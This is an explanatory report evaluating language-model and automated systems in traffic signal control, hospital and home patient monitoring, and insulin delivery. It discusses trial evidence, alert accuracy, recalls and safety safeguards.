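In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this arrangement at one simulated intersection. The model reads a short description of an incident and changes the controller's estimate of how many cars each lane can handle. If roadworks close a lane, for example, the model should set its capacity to zero so that the controller doesn't give a green light to cars that can't move. The controller still keeps each green between 15 and 45 seconds and each yellow at 3 seconds.

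The full system also gives the model a small library of past incidents and how experts handled them. The system then runs the language model a second time to check whether the first run identified the right lanes and made a sensible adjustment. It stores the feedback from this check for the next similar incident. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

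In heavy traffic after a crash blocked one approach, adding the full system to the max-pressure rule cut average delay from 306 seconds to 232. With roadworks, delay fell only from 140 seconds to 135. Another conventional controller, which forecasts traffic and plans ahead, averaged 216 seconds after the crash without a language model, so choosing a better controller helped more in that test than adding a language model to max-pressure. Adding the language model to the forecasting controller reduced its delay to 185 seconds.

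The researchers also tested two situations that were missing from the library: an ambulance that needed to pass, and elderly pedestrians walking at 0.7 metres per second. These are the results in heavy traffic with max-pressure:

| Measure and model | Controller alone | Model with basic instructions | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance delay, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6 s | 65.1 s | 5.2 s | 0 s |
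| Ambulance delay, GPT-4o | 97.6 s | 71.5 s | 71.0 s | 6.3 s |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time, DeepSeek-V3 | 30% | 4% | 84% | 99% |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time, GPT-4o | 30% | 16% | 98% | 99% |

Placing a conventional controller below a model doesn't make the model's advice harmless. With basic instructions, both models made the crossing much worse for elderly pedestrians. DeepSeek-V3 reduced the share who crossed in time from 30% to 4%, even though the controller kept its normal limits.

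The second encounter repeated the same incident, so the improvement shows that the system can learn from a recorded case. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new one. A real ambulance needs the system to work the first time, but on the first encounter the full system with GPT-4o cut the ambulance's delay by about a quarter, hardly more than basic instructions did.

Simpler remedies might also have worked. The comparison doesn't include ordinary ambulance preemption, which is meant to prevent this kind of delay. The pedestrian result comes from the minimum green of 30 seconds, which the researchers set for people walking at 1.3 metres per second. Someone walking at 0.7 metres per second covers only 21 metres in that time, which is less than the likely width of the eight-lane road. A longer green on request would help without a language model.

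*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* adds a safety filter between the model and the signal. If the model outputs a 60-second green and the maximum is 45, the filter shortens it to 45 or falls back on the conventional controller's choice. It also discards output in the wrong format and blocks any output that would skip a waiting pedestrian. The paper labels its results as illustrative figures to be replaced with real simulation output, so they aren't evidence that the design works. Wei and colleagues left a safety filter for future work.

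This kind of filter enforces limits, but it can't check whether a permitted request is sensible. It would allow a request to extend a green light from 20 seconds to 40 even if the road were empty.

### Why response delay matters

Traffic-R1 takes roughly two seconds to choose a phase, and a car moving at 44 feet per second travels 88 feet in that time. A car that was 200 feet away when the model received its data is then 112 feet away, too close to stop comfortably. The yellow light still protects the driver, so a slow answer shouldn't cause a crash by itself. But because its data is out of date, the model may end a green when a car no longer has room to stop comfortably, or respond to an ambulance that has already reached the queue.

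Wei and colleagues argue that phase changes require a response in under a second. In their design, the controller keeps running while the model computes its answer, so a late one only delays the adjustment.

The remaining danger is that an old adjustment stays in force. In their procedure, the model's last settings carry over until its next scheduled turn. If the model sets a lane's capacity to zero after a crash and then loses its connection, max-pressure will still calculate that no cars can leave the lane after it reopens. If the lane has a phase to itself, its drivers could wait for as long as another phase has a positive pressure. The signal monitor would not react, because a continuous red is legal. An expiry time on each adjustment would return the lane to its normal setting even if the model never reconnected.

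## AI agents that watch patients and raise alerts

A traffic-signal monitor works because engineers can list the forbidden combinations of lights in advance. No such list could include every way a patient might deteriorate, so hospitals rely heavily on alarms that each cover one measurement, such as a heart rate above 120 or blood oxygen below 90%.

Such limits often don't account for what is normal for the patient. Someone with severe lung disease may normally have an oxygen saturation of 89% and set off the alarm all day. Another patient's saturation may drop from 98% to 91% in an hour, which is much more worrying, without triggering any alarm.

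### Alarm fatigue

When most alerts are false or unimportant, staff tend to ignore them or answer them late, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) cites an intensive-care study in which only 15% of alarms were clinically relevant, and other studies in which clinicians overrode 38% to 60% of alerts from home monitoring and decision-support software. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has identified alarm-related incidents in which patients died.

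*Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on surgical wards where staff took a median of more than 100 minutes to acknowledge an alert. According to Edelson (2024), up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate, and late escalation of their care is common and linked to more deaths. An alert system can fail a patient by missing the deterioration, or by producing so many false alerts that staff miss the real one.

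### Heart-failure monitoring at home

Researchers tested remote monitoring of people with heart failure long before AI agents existed. Kim and colleagues recount three early trials that found no overall benefit. In Tele-HF, patients reported by telephone every day. Over six months, the average patient triggered 35 alerts that required staff to make contact, but the trial had no set procedure for responding to each alert. BEAT-HF added health coaching and did not reduce readmissions over 180 days. TIM-HF1 may have benefited one subgroup.

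A later trial, TIM-HF2, succeeded. Physicians staffed its monitoring centre day and night, followed set procedures and could change patients' medication. Deaths from any cause fell by 30% (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%), and days lost to unplanned hospital stays fell by 20%. The benefit disappeared within a year after monitoring ended.

Kim and colleagues blame the early failures largely on too much unfiltered data, which an AI agent could filter. But the BEAT-HF researchers suspected that changes in weight and symptoms may not give enough warning. If so, better filtering wouldn't solve the problem. TIM-HF2 combined monitoring with prompt treatment, so it doesn't show that an agent that only sorts readings would save lives.

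### Sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a more promising target for early warnings because earlier antibiotics can improve survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means there was a 63% chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect model would give 100%.

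Epic had reported much better accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

The model had also partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions, because its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

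TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins with sustained input from nurses and intensive-care doctors, had more encouraging results. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had 18.7% lower in-hospital mortality than patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time, after adjustment for differences between patients. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) rates this finding at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the shift is well staffed, and both affect survival regardless of response time.

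Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running at 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each one, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
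|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but most of the visits it flagged still did not involve sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

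### Do alerts improve outcomes?

An accurate alert helps a patient only if staff respond usefully. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to patients. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the AI group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

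One of the clearest successes combined a simple, fixed rule with an organised staff response. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that introduced automatic alerts on 45 wards at different times, in a randomised order. When a patient had at least two of three warning signs, the alert went to the nurse and the physician, and staff had to acknowledge it (NEJM Journal Watch). *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that the trial covered 60,000 adults and found fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days.

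Trials of learned models have had mixed results. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024), Rossetti and colleagues tested a model that learns from patterns in nurses' record-keeping and found a lower risk of death in the hospital units that used it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) lists one trial of sepsis monitoring that reduced mortality and another that had no material effect on the measured outcomes.

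Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested screens that displayed each patient's changing risk. The screens did not improve outcomes. However, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to move into those beds. This weakened the comparison because the two groups were no longer fully random.

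In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) used a language model to give physicians feedback on their sepsis care. Compliance with a standard set of treatment steps was 82.9%, compared with 70.1% in the control group, according to Clinical Trials Arena. There was no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or deaths within 30 days, but the trial had only 301 patients and could easily have missed an effect.

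### Sentinel

Sentinel is a language-model agent that assesses readings from patients at home. AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors people with chronic illnesses, built it on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a blood pressure cuff, oxygen sensor or scale sends a reading, the agent searches the patient's records using 21 software tools. It always looks up basic details, diagnoses, medications, hospital visits and past readings, then decides what else to check, such as clinical notes or records of phone calls. In tests, it used the tools about 14 times for a reading it classed as an emergency and 9 times for one it classed as harmless.

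The agent assigns each reading to one of four levels. An emergency requires contact with the patient within an hour, and an urgent case within 24 hours. A reading marked "monitor" needs a review within 14 days, and one marked "not an issue" needs no action.

In one case, an 87-year-old woman's weight of 72 kg looked unremarkable by itself, and most of the clinicians who graded the reading considered it harmless. The agent found that she had left hospital the day before, usually weighed 67 to 69 kg and took medication to remove excess fluid. It classed the reading as urgent because she was probably retaining fluid. Two physicians who later reviewed the case agreed that it was at least urgent.

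Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians from a panel of six graded each reading, and the researchers treated the majority grade as correct. They left out 33 readings on which all three clinicians gave different grades.

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. For emergencies, Sentinel's sensitivity was 95.8% (23 of 24). For all actionable cases, meaning emergencies and urgent cases together, it was 88.5%, with a specificity of 85.7%. The researchers also tested two conventional systems on the same readings:

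| | Sentinel | Fixed limits | Limits based on the patient's last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable cases flagged, out of 104 | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| Harmless cases flagged, out of 363 | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Alerts that were true | 64% | 41% | 46% |

The fixed limits caught ten more actionable cases than Sentinel but also raised 96 more false alerts. They flagged all 24 emergencies, though only as urgent, because they had no emergency level. The personalised limits did badly because they treated a patient's long-standing abnormal readings as normal.

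Sentinel also outperformed the clinicians in most respects. The researchers judged each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading, using only readings on which those two agreed, and judged Sentinel against the same pairs. Sentinel recognised 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60% for the clinicians as a group, and flagged 90.9% of actionable cases, compared with 69.5%.

According to the paper's text, Sentinel beat every clinician on both measures, but the results table shows that one nurse practitioner flagged 95% of actionable cases. The same nurse practitioner classed only one of eight emergencies as an emergency. At least six of the other seven must have been rated urgent, so someone would still have contacted those patients, but after a wait of up to a day.

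### How far to trust Sentinel's results

There were only 24 emergencies. If they were independent, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 80% and 99%. The comparison with clinicians includes 40 emergency judgements, but it can count the same reading up to three times.

The clinicians also worked from prepared summaries, typically spending 7 to 28 seconds on each reading, while the agent searched the records itself for about a minute and a half. The clinicians might have caught more if they had investigated the records as they would for a real patient. But busy staff may not have time for a full search, and an agent that does one for every reading could be useful for that reason alone.

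The clinicians' majority view is also an uncertain standard, since any two of them gave the same grade only 60% of the time and all three agreed on 43% of readings. Sentinel may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. Two physicians reviewed the 17 cases that Sentinel had rated at least two levels higher than the majority did, and eventually concluded that none was a clear over-reaction. But they could read the agent's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them. The researchers did not arrange a similar review of the 38 cases that Sentinel had rated lower than the majority did.

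AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and its authors include the company's chief executive and all six clinicians on the panel. The test used historical data from this one company, so it can't show whether Sentinel prevents deaths or hospital stays.

Sentinel's mistakes would matter most when it misses a problem. It rated 233 of the 500 readings "not an issue", which calls for no action. Staff can correct a false emergency when they phone the patient, but they have no such chance to catch a missed one.

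### Why most alerts can be false

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. In the Sentinel study it was 64% (92 of 144 alerts). It depends heavily on how common problems are, and 22% of the readings in this study were actionable.

Suppose the same agent monitors a healthier group in which only 2% of readings are actionable. Out of 10,000 readings, 200 are real problems and 9,800 are harmless. With a sensitivity of 88.5%, the agent catches 177 of the real problems. With a specificity of 85.7%, it wrongly flags 14.3% of the harmless readings, or about 1,401.

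Positive predictive value = 177 ÷ (177 + 1,401) ≈ 11%

Almost nine alerts in ten would be false, even though the agent is as accurate as before. To keep 64% of its alerts true, it would need a specificity of about 99%. With the fixed limits, fewer than 5% of alerts would be true.

Specificity may also change in practice, because healthy people's readings are often easier to dismiss. In a separate test on 100 randomly chosen readings, Sentinel rated about 10% as urgent or emergencies. With a specificity of 85.7%, it would be expected to flag about 14% even if nobody were ill. The sample was small enough for chance to explain the difference, so the 11% figure illustrates the problem but is not a forecast. A hospital would have to measure the value among its own patients.

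### ICUGuardian

An intensive-care patient produces new data all day, so an agent that assesses each reading separately may keep raising the same alert. ICUGuardian, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, tries to avoid this by keeping a record of each patient's stay. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, describe five language-model agents that share this record:

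- One agent writes a monitoring plan at the start, which the others cannot change.
- A second updates the patient's condition every hour, including trends and current treatments.
- A third compares the patient's condition with the plan and proposes alerts.
- A fourth writes a summary every 12 hours, and a fifth answers clinicians' questions.

The record keeps facts about the patient separate from the agents' own alerts, so that a past alert isn't later mistaken for a confirmed diagnosis. A fixed rule then determines which proposed alerts reach the staff. It blocks alerts about treatments the patient is already receiving. It also blocks repeat alerts about an unresolved problem, unless new evidence shows that the patient has become worse.

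The researchers tested ICUGuardian by replaying 100 intensive-care stays from US hospital databases, a total of 317.5 patient-days. At each of 7,742 hourly checks, the system could use only records dated up to that hour. The main comparison was with a single agent running on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. This agent could take notes but had neither the structured record nor the repeat-alert rule. These are the shares of events that each method detected:

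| | ICUGuardian | Single agent | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a new treatment (61 events) | 78.7% | 41.0% | 49.2% |
| Deterioration defined by several measurements (175 events) | 71.4% | 13.1% | 84.6% |
| One measurement crossing a danger limit (206 events) | 97.6% | 78.2% | 71.8% |

The treatments were drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation, continuous kidney support and blood products. ICUGuardian anticipated almost twice as many of them as the single agent did, while raising 69.1% fewer alerts (271 versus 876).

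A fixed rule detected more of the deteriorations that involved several measurements than ICUGuardian did, but it raised 45 alerts for each one it found, compared with ICUGuardian's 2.6. The fixed rule may have scored low on single measurements partly because, in the test, it checked only the latest readings each hour, while a real bedside monitor checks continuously.

In the test, 195 of ICUGuardian's 271 treatment alerts had no eligible matching treatment event. For 128 of those 195, the patient never received the treatment during the recorded stay. In 83 of the 128, the patient did have a relevant abnormality, so some of the alerts may have been reasonable. The researchers deliberately included a higher proportion of stays with treatment events than an ordinary unit would have. With fewer such events, an even larger share of the alerts would probably be false.

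Three intensive-care physicians then reviewed 46 alerts, each paired with the time when the corresponding treatment began. They did not know which time came from ICUGuardian. They judged the alert's timing appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments, and the median alert came 4.8 hours before treatment. Alerts more than 12 hours before treatment scored below the acceptable level. Every alert reviewed concerned a treatment the patient eventually received, so the review provides little evidence about false alarms.

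The physicians also asked the system 207 questions of their own. They considered 93.7% of its answers usable and raised no safety concern about 97.6%, compared with 84.1% and 91.8% for the single agent.

### How blocking an alert could cause harm

ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. In seven of these, it had recorded the abnormality but classified the patient as not yet meeting the criteria for treatment. The repeat-alert rule caused one of the other six misses.

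Only one of the 61 treatments was missed this way, but a busy ward could produce other misses that wouldn't appear in the replay. Suppose the system warns of low blood pressure at 10:00, but the nurse is with another patient and doesn't see the message. At 11:00 the pressure is still low but no lower, so the rule blocks a second alert. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the rule depends on the patient's condition and the alert history, and doesn't check whether anyone has responded.

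A wrong record could have the same effect. If the record lists a blood-pressure drug as running when the pump has stopped, the rule blocks any warning that the patient needs the drug, and the patient's pressure could keep falling.

A safer rule would block repeat alerts only after a clinician had acknowledged the first one, and would send the alert to someone else if nobody answered within a set time. The most dangerous measurements could also keep a separate alarm that the agent cannot silence. Both changes would bring back some unnecessary alerts. The hospital could review a sample of blocked alerts each week to check whether any of those patients were in fact deteriorating.

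### Missed patients, uneven accuracy and change over time

A system's reported sensitivity can leave out patients it never had a chance to assess. Epic's second model can't give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a blood count. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues therefore excluded 30% of sepsis cases from their analysis. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. Home monitoring has a similar gap, because a patient who feels too ill to step on the scale sends no reading for an agent to assess. Software should treat a missing reading as a possible problem.

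Gradual decline is also easy to miss if each check is considered on its own. Subaharan and colleagues tested a score that builds up over several hours, so that staff can notice rising risk before an alert. They used synthetic patients and chose the score's weights by judgement, so the score still needs testing on real patients.

Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's second model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy was closely associated with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major differences. But their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, those untreated patients would be counted as not having sepsis, and the check would not detect the problem.

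Sensors can also make an agent less accurate for some patients than for others. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can read too high in people with darker skin, so an agent that relies on the reading could underestimate how ill they are. Oximeters supplied 39% of the readings in the Sentinel study, but Kim and colleagues did not compare Sentinel's accuracy by race, sex, age or severity of disease.

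The right alert threshold also differs between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory could set the threshold at a score of 37, but Michigan had to set it at 14. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

A system that works well at first can become less accurate when a hospital's laboratory tests, equipment or patients change. It can also change the data by influencing staff. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can appear more accurate than it is. If early treatment prevents sepsis instead, a model retrained on the records could learn that the warning signs are harmless. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which suggests that these effects were small in their study.

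Replacing the underlying model is another change to a language-model agent. Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel with only one model and don't know how well it would work with another. A hospital could keep a fixed set of past cases and run every new version on them in shadow mode before letting it sort live readings.

### What a prospective trial would have to measure

Kim and colleagues plan to follow patients monitored by Sentinel and compare them with historical controls, which could make the system look better than it is. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after three hospital groups in England's health service introduced digital sepsis screening tools. After adjustment for trends that had already begun, the reduction was significant in only two of the groups.

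A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomise whole wards, or whole clinics for home monitoring, so that the same staff don't treat patients under both systems. They would need to analyse patients by their original assignment, even if the patients later moved, to reduce the bias that affected the trial of risk displays. The control group should have well-adjusted conventional alerts and the same level of staffing to respond to them. Otherwise researchers could attribute to the AI a benefit that came from having more nurses.

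The main outcome of a trial should matter to patients, such as deaths or unplanned days in hospital. Such a trial must be large. If 10% of patients normally die and the system reduces that to 9%, the trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigns whole wards to each group instead of individual patients.

The trial should also record how long staff take to respond to each alert and what they do. If deaths didn't fall, this would help to show whether the agent had missed patients, staff had ignored its alerts or treatment had come too late. To find missed cases, reviewers would have to examine every serious deterioration in both groups and a random sample of readings that the agent had dismissed.

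False alerts lead to unnecessary antibiotics, needless trips to hospital and less time for nurses to spend with other patients. The number of alerts per shift is therefore as important as the share that are true. The trial should run long enough to show whether staff still answer the alerts after several months, since alarm fatigue may not appear in the first few weeks.

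## Software that changes a patient's treatment

Alerting systems leave the treatment to staff. In a closed loop, the system's measurements change the treatment with no person in between. The main example in routine use is automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes. These systems mostly calculate doses with control formulas that engineers wrote, and don't use language models.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. Without enough insulin, their glucose rises, and within hours acids can start to build up in the blood. This condition, called diabetic ketoacidosis, can be fatal. Too much insulin makes glucose fall, which can cause confusion, a seizure or loss of consciousness, sometimes in less than an hour. Doctors usually advise keeping glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

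### From sensor to dose

A continuous glucose sensor has a thin filament just under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between cells, typically every five minutes. These readings lag several minutes behind blood glucose. A pump delivers insulin through a small tube, as a steady background flow plus larger single doses for meals or to lower high glucose.

Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so the controller has to act on a prediction. Control-IQ, the software in pumps from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, looks 30 minutes ahead. In a simplified example, suppose the readings have risen from 170 to 200 in 15 minutes. If the trend continues, glucose will be 260 half an hour from now. The target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50, and one unit from an earlier dose is still working:

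Dose = (260 − 110) ÷ 50 − 1 = 2 units

The controller subtracts active insulin for the same reason an ordering agent subtracts stock on order. Otherwise, the controller would give new doses without accounting for insulin that was still working, and the wearer's glucose could fall dangerously low a few hours later.

Control-IQ then automatically gives only 60% of the calculated correction, or 1.2 units here, and it gives automatic corrections at most once an hour. If it predicts that glucose will fall too low, it reduces or stops the background insulin. It can't remove insulin the pump has already delivered, so the wearer may still need to eat sugar.

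Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still tells the pump about meals. Glucose from a meal rises faster than insulin can act, so a controller that responded only after the sensor detected the rise would always deliver insulin too late.

If the sensor readings stop, the pump goes back to manual mode. It delivers the preset background flow, and the wearer decides on any extra doses. The preset flow does not adjust to current glucose, but it is what the same pump would deliver without automation.

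### Trial evidence

The main trial of Control-IQ, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the closed loop or to an ordinary pump with a sensor. Over six months, the closed-loop group increased its time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Both groups had sensors, so the gain probably came from the automation and not from more readings.

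Some people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, also need insulin injections. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants. Compared with conventional insulin delivery, automated delivery increased the time that glucose was in the normal range by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 27), or more than five hours a day. Average glucose was 1.54 millimoles per litre (about 28 mg/dL) lower. Nearly all the improvement came from less time with high glucose.

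The effects on glucose are large. Better glucose control should reduce damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, but trials of a few months are too short to measure this.

Like short pilots, small trials can miss rare faults. In Ali and colleagues' ten trials, 436 people used automated delivery, so a fault that harmed one user in 2,000 would have had about an 80% chance of harming none of them.

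### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong dose

Suppose a sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too high. When the wearer's glucose is 110, the reading is 170, so the controller adds insulin. Glucose falls and so does the reading. A simple controller that aims for 110 stops adding insulin only when the reading reaches that number, and by then actual glucose is 50, which is dangerously low. The same arithmetic works for any constant error:

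Actual glucose = target − (reading − actual glucose)

If the sensor reads 80 too low, the controller settles at an actual glucose of 110 + 80 = 190, which is unhealthy but much less urgent. A sensor stuck at a low value, such as 60, is worse because the controller stops the insulin and never receives the higher reading that would make it start again.

Commercial systems have target ranges and dose limits that can slow the drift or stop it earlier, but they don't reveal the error. When the controller adds insulin, the reading drops, just as it would with an accurate sensor. Software can reject an implausible jump, such as a fall of 100 mg/dL in five minutes, but a steady error produces plausible readings. The low-glucose alarm doesn't catch the error either, because it relies on the same sensor and doesn't sound at a reading of 110.

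A traffic signal monitor checks the lamp circuits separately from the controller, but an insulin pump usually has no second glucose sensor. The independent check is therefore a finger-prick test, which patients can't do while asleep.

### Sensor recalls

Glucose sensors have read both too high and too low. In 2024 Abbott Diabetes Care recalled some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because they could read too high. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) lists two injuries and no deaths.

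A much larger recall began in November 2025, this time over readings that were too low. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line for its Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that about half of those had already been used or had expired. By 24 November it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 in the US, and seven deaths, all outside the US. As of 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

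Neither notice attributes any of these injuries or deaths to automated dosing. Both describe a danger from people's own decisions after a false low reading, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping insulin. Some of the people harmed may have worn automated pumps, since the FDA's instructions mention users whose sensor connects to an insulin delivery device, but neither notice gives a number. An automated system could cut the insulin in response to the same false reading without anyone making a decision. The recall shows how dangerous a bad sensor can be, but it can't show whether automation reduced or increased the harm.

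A correct reading can also fail to reach the wearer. *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (American College of Physicians, 2025) describes a recall of Dexcom receivers whose speakers might not sound an alert when glucose was dangerously low or high.

### Pump recalls

Two recalls in 2025 involved the software that calculates doses. In February, Tandem found a defect in a new version of its controller, Control-IQ+. When the pump loses contact with the sensor for a while, the software fills in the missing readings to estimate the trend. It filled them in incorrectly if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, and could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

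The FDA put this recall in Class I, its most serious category, but few people had the software. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 63 pumps, and its *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers another 85. Tandem told users to turn Control-IQ+ off at once and let the pump run on its programmed settings. The fallback worked as intended, because people could keep using the pump without the faulty automation.

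The other dosing defect affected many more devices. In August 2025 Tandem began a recall because Control-IQ+, when paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor, could give an unexpected automatic correction dose that could push glucose too low. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of the FDA's record, lists 122,958 units in the less serious Class II.

The notices with the most reported pump injuries concern failures to deliver insulin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the t:slim X2 describes faulty speaker wiring that could shut the pump down. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Tandem Mobi describes software that could wrongly detect a fault in the vibration motor, which plays no part in pumping insulin. When this happened, the pump stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the sensor.

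Insulet's Omnipod, an insulin pump that sticks to the skin, had two manufacturing faults in 2026. In March Insulet reported small tears in the internal tubing of some Omnipod 5 pods, which let insulin leak inside the device. In May it announced another tubing problem, which also affected older Omnipod models. Two FDA notices, both titled *Insulin Pump Recall*, give the injury counts for the two faults.

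The most recent case is another false alarm in the Mobi. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some pumps detected a blockage where there was none and suspended the insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. None of the notices in the table reports a death:

| Date | Pump | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Tandem t:slim X2 | Speaker wiring stops the pump | 59 injuries |
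| October 2025 | Tandem Mobi | False motor fault stops the pump | 4 serious injuries by 4 November |
| March 2026 | Omnipod 5 | Torn tubing leaks insulin | 476 serious injuries by 17 April |
| May 2026 | Several Omnipod models | Torn tubing reduces delivery | 24 serious injuries by 20 May |
| November 2026 | Tandem Mobi | False blockage alarms suspend insulin | 1,248 serious injuries by 28 October |

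These counts don't measure the pumps' relative safety, because some pumps have more devices in use than others and a report doesn't prove that the fault caused the injury. The number of recalled units can also be misleading. The March recall covered 1,240,115 pods, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1797-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2026), but far fewer people were using them because a wearer replaces a pod about every three days.

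Still, the blockage alarms show why stopping, the usual safe fallback, can be dangerous in an insulin pump. A pump that stops when it detects a fault can't deliver an overdose, but the wearer still needs insulin. Pump users normally have only fast-acting insulin in their bodies, and it wears off within hours, so someone who sleeps through a false alarm could wake up seriously ill. If false alarms keep coming, the wearer may also respond more slowly, for the same reason nurses do.

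When a tube leaks in a closed-loop insulin system, the sensor correctly detects rising glucose and the controller responds with more insulin, which leaks too. The controller also counts the leaked insulin as active, so it may hold back later corrections. Software can look for signs of a leak, such as glucose that stays high despite repeated doses, but an illness or a meal the patient hasn't entered can produce the same pattern.

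### Language-model agents that adjust medicines

Researchers are now trying to give software a much broader role in treatment. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, is paying for the development of agents that care for people with heart disease between appointments. The programme's page, *ADVOCATE*, describes agents that autonomously change patients' medicines, appointments, diet and exercise. ARPA-H's call for proposals also lists writing prescriptions and supporting diagnoses as tasks for the agents.

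An insulin controller chooses the dose of one drug that a doctor has already prescribed, but people with heart failure often take several drugs. An agent that can raise, lower or maintain the dose of each of six drugs has 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, not counting new drugs. Setting a maximum dose for each drug wouldn't make every combination safe. For example, two common heart-failure drugs can both raise potassium in the blood, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heartbeat even if each dose is within its limit.

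The controller is also more predictable, because its control formula gives the same dose every time it has the same readings, settings and dose history. It can still make errors, as Control-IQ+ showed, but engineers could state exactly when that system's February defect occurred, reproduce it and test the correction. A language-model agent might respond differently to "my ankles are a bit puffy" and "my legs have swollen", and nobody can list every way a patient might describe the same symptom.

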